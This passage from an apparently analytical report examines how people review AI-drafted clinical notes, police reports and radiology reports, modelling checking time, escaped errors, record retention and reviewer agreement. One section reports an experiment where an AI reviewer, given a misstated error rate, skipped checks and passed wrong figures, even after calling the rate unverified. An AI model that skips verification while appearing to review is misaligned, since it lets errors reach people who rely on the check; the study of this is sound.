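Each link supports a statement in the output, so links can't reveal what the output left out. Williams raised this objection to reviewing legal drafts. The court trial partly avoided the problem by giving everyone a checklist. If a file lacked a sworn declaration, the student saw that a requirement was unmet.

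A clinical note has no such checklist. In Biro's test of ambient scribes, 88 of the 127 errors that the residents found were omissions. A reviewer who checked every sentence against its linked source and made no mistakes could find at most the other 39 (31%), unless they happened to hear the missing details while replaying nearby audio. Software could also mark the parts of a transcript that no sentence in the note cites. Much of the marked text would be small talk, but an omitted drug allergy would be marked too.

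A link can also show correctly where an answer came from even though the answer is wrong. If a system mistakes an invoice's subtotal for the total due and links to it, the digits in the answer will match those on the invoice. A reviewer can catch the mistake only by reading the label beside the figure, so the linked view has to include that label.

Reviewers may not open the link. In the court trial, the website recorded decisions, time and confidence, but Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students opened the cited pages. The quotations appeared beside the recommendation, so students could decide without opening those pages. A student who decided quickly might have found the quotation sufficient or might not have read it. Researchers could find out by logging which links people open and planting some statements that the linked passage contradicts.

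Police software can include the source recording without letting every officer play it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the recording and its transcript appear beside the draft while the officer edits. But when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read the transcript and generate drafts from it, but can't play the recording until an administrator gives them permission. Until then, an officer can check the draft only against their own memory and a transcript that may contain the same mistakes as the draft.

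Departments can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words before submitting it. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without consulting the recording. The logs are more useful because, EFF found, they record when a user accesses a piece of evidence. A department could use them to look for officers who signed a report without opening the recording, but they wouldn't show whether an officer who opened it played the relevant passage.

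### When the recording is gone

Some healthcare organisations delete the audio once the clinician has signed the note, as NHS England's guidance allows. Deletion protects patients, because a consultation can contain intimate details that do not belong in the record and that a hacker could steal. But it leaves the signed note as the only account apart from people's memories.

Without a recording, nobody can check what a patient said if the patient later denies having said that they stopped taking a drug. The hospital also can't learn how many errors its clinicians miss. Zhou and colleagues could count missed errors because they had recordings, which Guo and colleagues lacked.

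What a later checker can establish depends on which records survive:

| Surviving records | What a checker can establish |
|---|---|
| Recording, first draft and final text | Which errors the AI made, and which of them the reviewer corrected |
| Recording and final text | Which errors remain, but not whether the AI or the reviewer introduced them |
| First draft and final text | What the reviewer changed, but not whether either version was right |
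| Final text only | Only what the reviewer approved |

A hospital can measure the error rate in its signed notes without keeping every recording. If 5% of the notes contain a serious error, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 400 recordings, with their drafts and final notes. It would have to choose the sample before deleting the other recordings, and the sample wouldn't help a patient whose recording had been deleted.

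### Keeping the first draft of a police report

Police departments usually face the reverse problem, since they have the body-camera recording but may lack the AI's draft. EFF investigated Axon's Draft One using police records and the company's manuals. When EFF published its findings in July 2025, the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window.

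An Axon product manager told a panel that Draft One deliberately doesn't keep its first draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared that draft to the versions an officer writes and discards in a word processor, which nobody has to keep. EFF rejects the comparison because an officer's discarded drafts all come from one person, while Draft One writes the first version and the officer edits it. Without that first version, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer introduced a false sentence.

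EFF also found that some departments couldn't identify their AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to list them, but the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure in each report, so a keyword search turned up more than 3,000 from about four months.

Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency must now keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as it keeps the official report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, in October 2025, the Kiowa County Press reported. The official report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote some or all of it, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to present the software's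 mistake as the officer's own words.

Axon changed its product in response to laws of this kind. According to its May 2026 guide, a feature released in December 2025 lets departments download original drafts from a report. Departments can also now produce a report of Draft One use across all their officers, a function that EFF could not find in the earlier software. But draft retention is off by default. When a department turns it on, the system keeps only the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the police report, not any edited versions.

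Even a retained draft may not show where a statement came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details for the software to include when it writes the draft, and Axon doesn't store these notes. If the draft includes a smell of alcohol that nobody mentions on the recording, a lawyer can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the software made it up. Stanley's proposal for dictated reports would avoid this, because the department would keep the officer's spoken account.

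The recording may also be deleted before the report is. California's section requires agencies to identify the footage but doesn't itself require them to keep it as long as the report. One Axon setting deletes each draft along with its recordings, and the guide warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than evidence.

Other states require less. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025) requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has reviewed the report for accuracy, but it does not require keeping a copy of the draft. CNA (2026), a research organisation, compares police AI rules in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and lists draft retention among California's requirements.

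### Disclosure in Maricopa County

A court may learn little from a disclosure that AI helped write a report, as a case in Arizona showed. On 29 October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper reported smelling alcohol on the man's breath and seeing six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. According to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026), the report ended with a notice that a tool called Truleo AI had assisted and that the facts came solely from the officer's account.

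Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the man, saying he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations and so couldn't determine probable cause, the grounds required for an arrest. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), he added that the case could still go forward. A lawyer for the state police said department policy requires troopers to check a draft against body-camera footage and correct any errors, but there was no mention of such a check in the report's notice.

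Fenzel couldn't tell whether the allegations came from the trooper or the tool, which is different from finding an error. A microphone can't pick up the smell of alcohol, so that allegation, at least, may well have been the trooper's own. The first draft, together with whatever the trooper had typed or dictated into the tool, could have shown whether it was.

The warning that Grigg reported was an email about AI disclosures that the Maricopa County prosecutor's office sent to police agencies on 10 November. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the office admitted it didn't know exactly what judges expected, but offered a template. Officers would declare that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that every fact came from their own investigation.

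That wording may suit software that tidies up an officer's own account. An officer who used Draft One to write a narrative from a recording could hardly sign that statement truthfully, because the software also chose which facts to include. Like the notice in the drunk-driving case, the template relies on the officer's word for what the AI did.

Two days after the email, police in Gilbert, in the same county, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance. Their report carried Draft One's standard acknowledgement that the officer had reviewed and edited the text. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the report described no specific threat and no movement towards the alleged victim. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much of the narrative the AI had written. The acknowledgement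 didn't identify which sentences came from the software, and the department could identify them only if it had switched on draft retention.

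## Does review cost less than it saves?

Links and surviving recordings make an output easier to check, but checking still takes time, and organisations buy drafting tools largely to save time. A reviewer can always finish sooner by checking less, so review times mean little without a count of the errors missed.

### Counting minutes and errors together

Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against three companies' accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Judged only on time, the second analyst did far better, but somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

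Lijo therefore compares the whole work process with and without the tool, measuring time saved and excess escapes. Time saved is the reduction in working time when people use the tool, as a share of the time they take without it. Excess escapes are the share of finished outputs containing an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they don't. Both groups' outputs need an audit, since people also make mistakes without the tool, and the auditor should not know which outputs involved AI.

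When a tool saves time but lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even time for fixing an error. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix.

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task that the AI model GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of their answers were correct. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were correct. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

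Review also limits how much a model can speed up the whole job. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, even a model that answers instantly can make the work at most 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's announcement said models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time.

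### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo also offers a model of how long it makes sense to check a draft. It uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of drafts that contain an error | 10% or 1% |
| *V* | Minutes spent checking a draft | To be worked out |
| κ | Average minutes needed to find an error that is there | 5 |
| *R* | Minutes needed to repair an error found in review | 10 |
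| *c* | Minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever spends them | 600 |

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

When κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds 63% of the remaining errors in each additional five minutes, so each period yields fewer errors than the last.

Catching an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, here 590. At the start of a check, each minute finds an error in about *q*/κ of drafts and so saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes on average. If that is less than the minute it costs, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. The two are equal when the error rate is

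*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

which is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above this rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking would save only one minute. That happens after

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. For three error rates, the formulas give:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
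| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

When the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes per draft, but the same number of wrong drafts go out. That number falls only once the error rate drops below 0.85%, by which point reviewers have stopped checking drafts.

At a 1% error rate, review is hardly worth doing, because it lowers the expected time spent on a draft, including repairs and later consequences, only from 6.0 minutes to 5.9. At 10%, it lowers that time from 60 minutes to about 18. Reviewers who catch a low share of errors may therefore be careless, or they may be sensibly putting less effort into checking a good tool.

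The threshold also changes if reviewers count only their own losses. A clinician who would lose only 60 of the 600 minutes has a threshold of 5/50, or 10%, and so has no personal reason to check a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong.

If evidence links made errors easier to find and halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the escape rate would halve to 0.42%. Omissions are harder to find. If finding a missing fact took an hour on average, the threshold would be about 10%, and looking for omissions in most drafts would cost more than it saved.

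### Trusting a tool too much

Suppose the tool gets 10% of drafts wrong but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%. Less checking and fewer repairs save the reviewer about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors take up about 46 minutes per draft later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

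If a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks a little, the loss per draft is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*). The same formula applies when the reviewer overestimates the error rate, with *m* below 1. A reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft, far less than one who overtrusts it by the same factor.

Lijo requires 352 clean audits before anyone stops checking, which would take about 70 hours at 12 minutes each. Many good tools would also fail, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through them all without an error only about one time in six.

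### The model's assumptions and its test

The formulas assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that every repair works, and that reviewers never change something that was right. They also assume that the reviewer decides beforehand how long to check. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the escape rate varies slightly, and falls to 0.77% for a tool with a 10% error rate.

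The detection curve matters more because it describes a search that can go on indefinitely, whereas someone comparing nine figures with nine lines of accounts eventually finishes. When Lijo tried curves with other shapes, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed. The conclusion about over-trust doesn't depend on the curve's shape: trusting a tool too much never makes a reviewer check longer or let fewer errors through.

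Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no human participants. The reviewer checked briefs that each gave nine figures from company accounts and contained at most one planted error. It could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 600 minutes, so checking all nine lines took 27 minutes and saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

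When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. The predicted constant escape rate did not appear, because reviews with all nine lookups caught every seeded error.

In another test, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that only 3% were. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the test's stated times, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but took up 135 minutes afterward. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so wrong figures went out only when it hadn't looked up the relevant line. Warning it to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly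 helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment shows how an AI reviewer can go wrong when its instructions misstate the error rate. It is weak evidence about doctors or police officers, who aren't given a list of costs and have to guess how reliable a tool is.

### No measurable saving in police reports

The best evidence on human reviewers' time comes from a trial of Axon's Draft One. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports as usual or with the software. The records system logged when an officer opened a new report and when they submitted it, so the recorded time covered the whole job, including any reading and editing of the draft.

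The researchers found no significant effect on the time per report in their main analysis, then repeated it without long reports. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Number | Estimated change with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 29.7 minutes less | 107 less to 48 more |
| Without the longest 5% | 717 | 2.9 minutes more | 4 less to 10 more |
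| Under four hours | 732 | 2.1 minutes more | 6 less to 10 more |
| Under one hour | 496 | 0.4 minutes more | 3 less to 4 more |

The first estimate is almost useless by itself because 23 reports stayed open for at least four hours. They made the variation around the average time about ten times larger than the 47 minutes or so the researchers had planned for. The other rows are more precise, but excluding reports that took long could hide an effect on long reports. An analysis of the logarithm of time, which gives extreme values less weight, estimated that time fell by about 2%, with a range from a 20% decrease to a 20% increase. A comparison using a full year's 6,084 reports also found no significant effect.

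So the trial's results are consistent with a modest saving, but not with one as large as Axon advertises. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* traces the advertised figure, an 82% cut in report-writing time, to a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Adams called the number "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports that the same department took eight minutes per report with the software and 23 without, which would be a cut of 65%.

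Adams and colleagues suggest that a quick draft might not shorten the job because many officers already start from templates for common offences, and because the software drafts only the narrative. A report also includes a lot of data entry, with separate entries for each victim, witness, suspect and piece of property.

The trial's timings may even have left out some of the work. Its training video taught officers to say aloud what they were doing and seeing, and to record a spoken summary on their body cameras. Any time they spent on this came before they opened the report, so the trial didn't measure it.

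Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the department after the trial. Of the officers who had used the tool, 48% said it saved them time. But officers who had used it and officers who hadn't did not differ significantly in their views on whether such a tool speeds up writing, so those views may come more from expectation than from experience. Supervisors also said that reports were better and more complete. In Adams's other study, however, supervisors didn't know which reports involved AI, and they rated those reports lower on accuracy.

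Software developers have made the same mistake as the police officers. Lijo notes that developers in a study by the research organisation METR misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. When an organisation asks its staff whether a tool saves time, their answers will mainly reflect whether they like it.

Anchorage's police department dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but didn't find them, partly because officers needed time to review the drafts. This is only one department's impression, but it is consistent with the Manchester trial.

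### Faster radiology reports

Radiologists seem to save time by working from AI drafts, though the size of the saving varies greatly. Huang and colleagues timed 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists at Northwestern Medicine wrote from AI drafts, and compared them with the same number that the same radiologists had written before they used the tool. The average time fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists without the tool did not get faster over the same period.

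The study's blinded raters found no significant difference in accuracy between 400 reports written with the tool and 400 written without it. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier, unassisted ones. Corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed, and the ratings could have missed a small change. Even so, the study was right to measure both savings and quality, and its results suggest a modest saving with no obvious loss of quality.

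The radiologists finished sooner even though they changed the drafts substantially. In the median chest report, the number of words they added, removed or replaced was 31% of the draft's length, and for other parts of the body it was 63%. But the study wasn't randomised, and the radiologists who chose to use the drafts may be the ones the drafts help most.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found a much larger saving at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, on the same X-rays with it. The software sorted the X-rays by urgency and looked for ten kinds of finding, presenting each as a tag with a heatmap and a probability. Radiologists accepted or rejected each tag, and the software put the accepted ones into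 an editable report.

| Category assigned by the AI | X-rays | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 415 | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 2 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Critical | 28 | 3 minutes | 1 minute 56 seconds |
| All | 1,054 | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |

Several features of the study could exaggerate the saving. The AI session always came second, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray. They had to use the reporting tool, which is usually optional in practice. Different computer systems timed the two sessions, and the one used for the first session appears to have recorded only whole minutes, which is coarse for a result of 12 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues also did not assess accuracy, which is the other half of what Lijo asks for.

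Other studies found less benefit. Sridharan and colleagues cite a trial in an emergency department where AI made no significant difference to efficiency, and a study of prostate scans in which AI slowed the work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies and finds the gains concentrated in normal images. In one Korean study of 18,680 chest X-rays, AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. The time for X-rays with findings did not change significantly (18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it).

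The review also includes a test of AI-drafted reports in which radiologists' reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and they detected several kinds of finding more often. However, that study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model.

### What a radiologist can check in 12 seconds

Twelve seconds may be enough for a radiologist's usual look at a normal X-ray. In the Korean study, radiologists spent an average of 13.1 seconds on normal chest X-rays without AI and 10.8 seconds with it. Most of the two minutes in Singapore may therefore have gone on dictating and finalising the text. If the software removed only that work, the radiologists looked as carefully as before and the review added almost no work.

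The radiologists may also have looked at the images less. In Taib's study of mammograms, each fixation lasted a little over half a second. At that pace, a radiologist can fixate on about 20 places in 12 seconds. In that time they have to search the whole image, read the draft and approve it. A quarter of the X-rays that the AI called normal took eight seconds or less.

Lijo's detection curve implies that the share of errors a reviewer finds in a given time depends on the kind of error. In 12 seconds, radiologists would find 63% of cases of an abnormality that takes them an average of 12 seconds to find, but only 18% if it takes an average of a minute. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured κ for chest X-rays, but they suggest that a quick look could be adequate for a collapsed lung and poor for a faint nodule behind the heart.

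"Normal" in this study also means that the AI detected none of its ten target findings. If it missed a tumour and detected nothing else, the X-ray would be in this group. The radiologist would have no tag to accept or reject, only a report that everything was fine. The fastest reviews were therefore of the X-rays where a missed finding would be hardest to notice.

Sridharan and colleagues find the radiologists' edits somewhat reassuring. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the AI had not flagged in 3.1%. The removals show that they considered the AI's findings. The additions are harder to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the AI missed little or that the radiologists overlooked what it missed. The same X-rays already had reports written without AI, so the researchers could look for findings that appear in those reports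 but not in the ones written with AI. It would be worth having another radiologist review any such findings.

### Editing ultrasound reports and clinical notes

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, found that radiologists took an average of 68.4 seconds to edit AI-drafted reports on the liver and gallbladder. Other radiologists could tell the AI's reports from human ones 85% of the time before editing, but did no better than chance afterwards. This doesn't show that the edited reports were correct. The study also didn't time reports written from scratch, so we don't know whether editing AI drafts saved time.

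The measured saving from ambient scribes is small. In a research summary published by the ACLU of Oregon, Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein in which scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients but did not reduce their after-hours work. Adams also cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

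Saving thirteen minutes over eight hours leaves little time for more careful checking. A clinician who sees 20 patients in that time saves about 39 seconds per patient, after whatever review they already do. If they now skim the notes and a proper check would take one more minute per patient, using the scribe would add about seven minutes to their day. The scribe might still be worth having, for example because it lets the clinician look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

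### Checking 500 answers an hour

People who check image-and-text data for training AI models work faster still. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) used software to edit photographs so that a wrong answer to a question became right. For example, if a model had counted four elephants in a picture of three, the software could add an elephant. Twelve professional annotators then judged whether each edited image supported its answer, reviewing 500 samples an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds.

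The review cost 0.0568 yuan per sample, about a sixth of the 0.35 yuan it cost to generate an image. The software produced 137,097 successful edits, and 43,483 remained after human review and the removal of duplicates. One annotator could look at all 137,097 edits once in about 274 hours.

Such speed makes more sense here than in a hospital. The annotator compares one short answer with one picture and discards the sample if unsure. Wrongly rejecting a good sample wastes less than half a yuan, and one bad sample among tens of thousands does little harm to a model. In Lijo's terms, *c* is tiny, so only a quick glance is worthwhile.

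Seven seconds won't suit every question equally. About 30% of the approved samples involve general counting and 9% involve reading charts. Counting three elephants takes a moment, but verifying a summary of a chart with six categories takes longer. In the first round, only one annotator saw each sample. Reviewers then checked each group of related images again and sent an annotator's work to somebody else if it failed. Cui and colleagues give no detection rate for this procedure, so the hourly figure measures only speed.

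### Who does the extra work

Often one person saves time by using AI and another has to check the output. A radiologist who edits an AI draft saves writing time and also does the checking, but in an office, one person may generate a report and send it to another for approval.

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report from a panel discussion with people in industry that someone with little knowledge of a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Authors used to do about 80% of the work on such a report and reviewers about 20%, and Tate and Yang say AI has reversed these shares. These are impressions from one panel, not measurements, but the shift is plausible because AI speeds up writing much more than it speeds up expert reading.

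If a company measures only the author's time, the report appears to have taken half an hour instead of several days. That leaves out the afternoon the expert spent reviewing it. Tate and Yang want organisations to budget for review as part of the work.

When drafts are easier to produce, there are also more of them to review. In an invented example using Lijo's curve, the number of drafts grows but the reviewer still has only two hours a day. Errors appear in 10% of drafts, and κ is 5 minutes.

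| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Wrong drafts received | Share caught | Wrong drafts that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 70% | 0.60 |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 45% | 2.2 |

When the number of drafts quadruples, about 24 times as many errors escape review, even though the tool is no worse and the reviewer works just as hard. The total rises from one wrong draft every 11 days to more than two a day. If the reviewer keeps checking each draft as carefully as before, the queue grows instead. Tate and Yang report that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go", meaning they approve work they haven't properly checked.

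Adams and colleagues suggested that if AI improved the quality of police reports, sergeants might send fewer back, which would save the department time even if officers wrote no faster. The later study of supervisors gives little support to this idea, since supervisors approved AI-assisted reports no more often than others.

Radiologists could face a similar increase in volume without any second reviewer. The Singapore hospital reports on about 145,000 chest X-rays a year. At the study's median times, a radiologist would report on about 30 an hour without AI and 110 with it. Radiologists' work gets easier if the hospital uses the time saved to shorten a backlog or give them breaks. If it gives each of them more X-rays instead, they make almost four times as many judgements in the same working day, with less routine typing between judgements.

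Neither radiology study shows how such a day affects people. Huang and colleagues call for longer studies of burnout and of whether savings on single reports add up to higher productivity. Tate and Yang say the organisations they spoke with already see burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among expert reviewers. When experts leave, less senior staff may replace them, and Tate and Yang expect these replacements to trust AI text more readily and sign it off faster.

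The same companies may also be hiring fewer juniors, because AI now writes the first drafts that juniors used to write. Tate and Yang ask where the next expert reviewers would then come from. Radiology trainees, for example, learn partly by drafting reports that a senior colleague corrects. A hospital that leaves the drafting to software saves trainees time now, but has to find another way to teach them to recognize a wrong report.

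## Do reviewers agree with one another?

Every count of caught and missed errors depends on someone's judgment of what counts as an error. If two reviewers judge the same notes differently, a hospital's measured error rate depends partly on who checked them. Researchers assess agreement between reviewers by having two or more people review the same items independently and comparing their verdicts.

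### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even when neither reviewer looks at the items, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree on nearly everything.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

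Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything less. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer gives each verdict. If two reviewers each pick 90% of items at random to call correct, they will both say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%.

Suppose two reviewers each check 100 AI answers and agree on 86 of them:

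| | Each calls 50% correct | Each calls 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 43 | 83 |
| Both say "wrong" | 43 | 3 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Most real review looks more like the 90% case, because most outputs are right. In that case, each reviewer flags ten answers as wrong, but only three answers are on both lists. Replacing one reviewer with the other would change seven of the ten answers to be fixed.

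Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items. It works for any number of reviewers, even when some verdicts are missing. In the example, the alpha values are 0.72 and 0.23, almost the same as the kappa values.

The choice of *P*ₑ affects kappa. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, built a benchmark of photographs in which annotators labelled the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. Annotators labelled 120 examples twice, and their raw agreement averaged 86% across several kinds of label. Dai and colleagues reported this as a kappa of 0.72 by assuming 50% chance agreement. They reason that each photograph lies near a boundary between two stages, so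 annotators have two options.

But chance agreement in Cohen's kappa depends on how often each annotator chose each option. With two options, chance agreement is 50% only if at least one annotator chose both equally often. The 86% is also an average that includes other labels, such as whether the relevant person is visible. If two annotators each answered yes for nine photographs in ten, chance agreement on that label would be 82%. For a label with many options used equally often, it would be well below 50%. The real kappa could therefore be higher or lower than 0.72.

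### High agreement and a kappa of zero

Raw agreement and kappa can diverge widely. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 clinical notes on a five-point scale. For internal consistency, they gave identical scores to 87.3% of the notes, but kappa was −0.05. For freedom from hallucination, they gave identical scores to 74.5%, and kappa was 0. For accuracy, they gave identical scores to only 60%, but kappa was higher, at 0.28.

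A kappa near zero means that the two groups did not tend to mark down the same notes, so a hospital that wanted to find its worst notes would have learned little from either group. The evaluators may still have been careful. Their scores were almost always within a point of each other, and if nearly every note deserves the same high score, there is little variation to agree about.

Agreement was also weak in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, where pairs of doctors in training scored AI summaries of 31 recorded calls about heart attack patients. Their scores matched 62% of the time. The average kappa, weighted so that close scores counted as partial agreement, was 0.19.

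### Easy and hard questions

Reviewers agree much more when they have a narrow question and can see the answer. Singla and colleagues had two or three annotators judge whether each of 2,160 machine-written answers about images was correct. The annotators agreed about 98% of the time, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 across four types of question.

Some of that agreement could come from automation bias, because all the annotators saw the same proposed answer. Agreeing that an answer is wrong is also easier than agreeing on the right one. For the hardest type of question, raw agreement was 98.3% and alpha was 0.86, which imply that annotators marked only about 6% or 7% of the answers incorrect. Yet the review changed 42.8% of those answers. Alpha measures agreement only on whether the answers were correct, so the high value doesn't show that annotators would have written the same corrections.

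Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, asked the harder question of whether an AI-generated picture expresses a particular cultural value. In a classroom scene, for example, a teacher leaning towards a pupil who is speaking might be evidence of equality between them. Three annotators reviewed each of 60 pictures. They accepted or rejected each item on a list of possible evidence that AI models had proposed, and could add evidence of their own.

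Alpha was 0.62 when the models had looked at the picture before making the list and 0.44 when they had seen only a written description of the scene, although the pictures and the annotators were the same. The verdicts also changed. For the value concerning people's attitudes to uncertainty, a majority of annotators found support for one attitude or the other in 33 of 120 judgements when the list came from the picture, and in 16 when it came from the description.

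The annotators could have closed that gap by adding the missing evidence, but they added only 17 items that were missing from every model's output. People checking a list mostly judge what is on it, just as reviewers of clinical notes mostly judge what is in the draft.

Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, measured agreement among radiologists. Four specialists and four trainees compared trainees' drafts of 100 breast-imaging reports with the versions that senior radiologists finalised. People wrote the drafts, but the task resembles checking an AI draft against a reference report.

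| Question | Reviewers per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer about the image correct? | 2–3 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Does the draft omit or add an important finding? | 8 | 0.77 |
| Does the picture express this value? (evidence listed from the picture) | 3 | 0.62 |
| Does the draft misuse or omit technical terms? | 8 | 0.60 |
| Does the draft's diagnostic category contradict its description? | 8 | 0.57 |
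| Does the picture express this value? (evidence listed from a description) | 3 | 0.44 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because alpha also depends on how common each verdict is. But their order makes sense, since agreement falls as the question requires more judgement. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* found a similar pattern in reports on hospital incidents, where raters disagreed more about the items that explain an incident than about those that describe it.

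Reviewers find it even harder to agree on questions of degree. When Lyu and colleagues asked annotators which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly, or whether they were about the same, pairs agreed only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

### An audit of three ambient scribes

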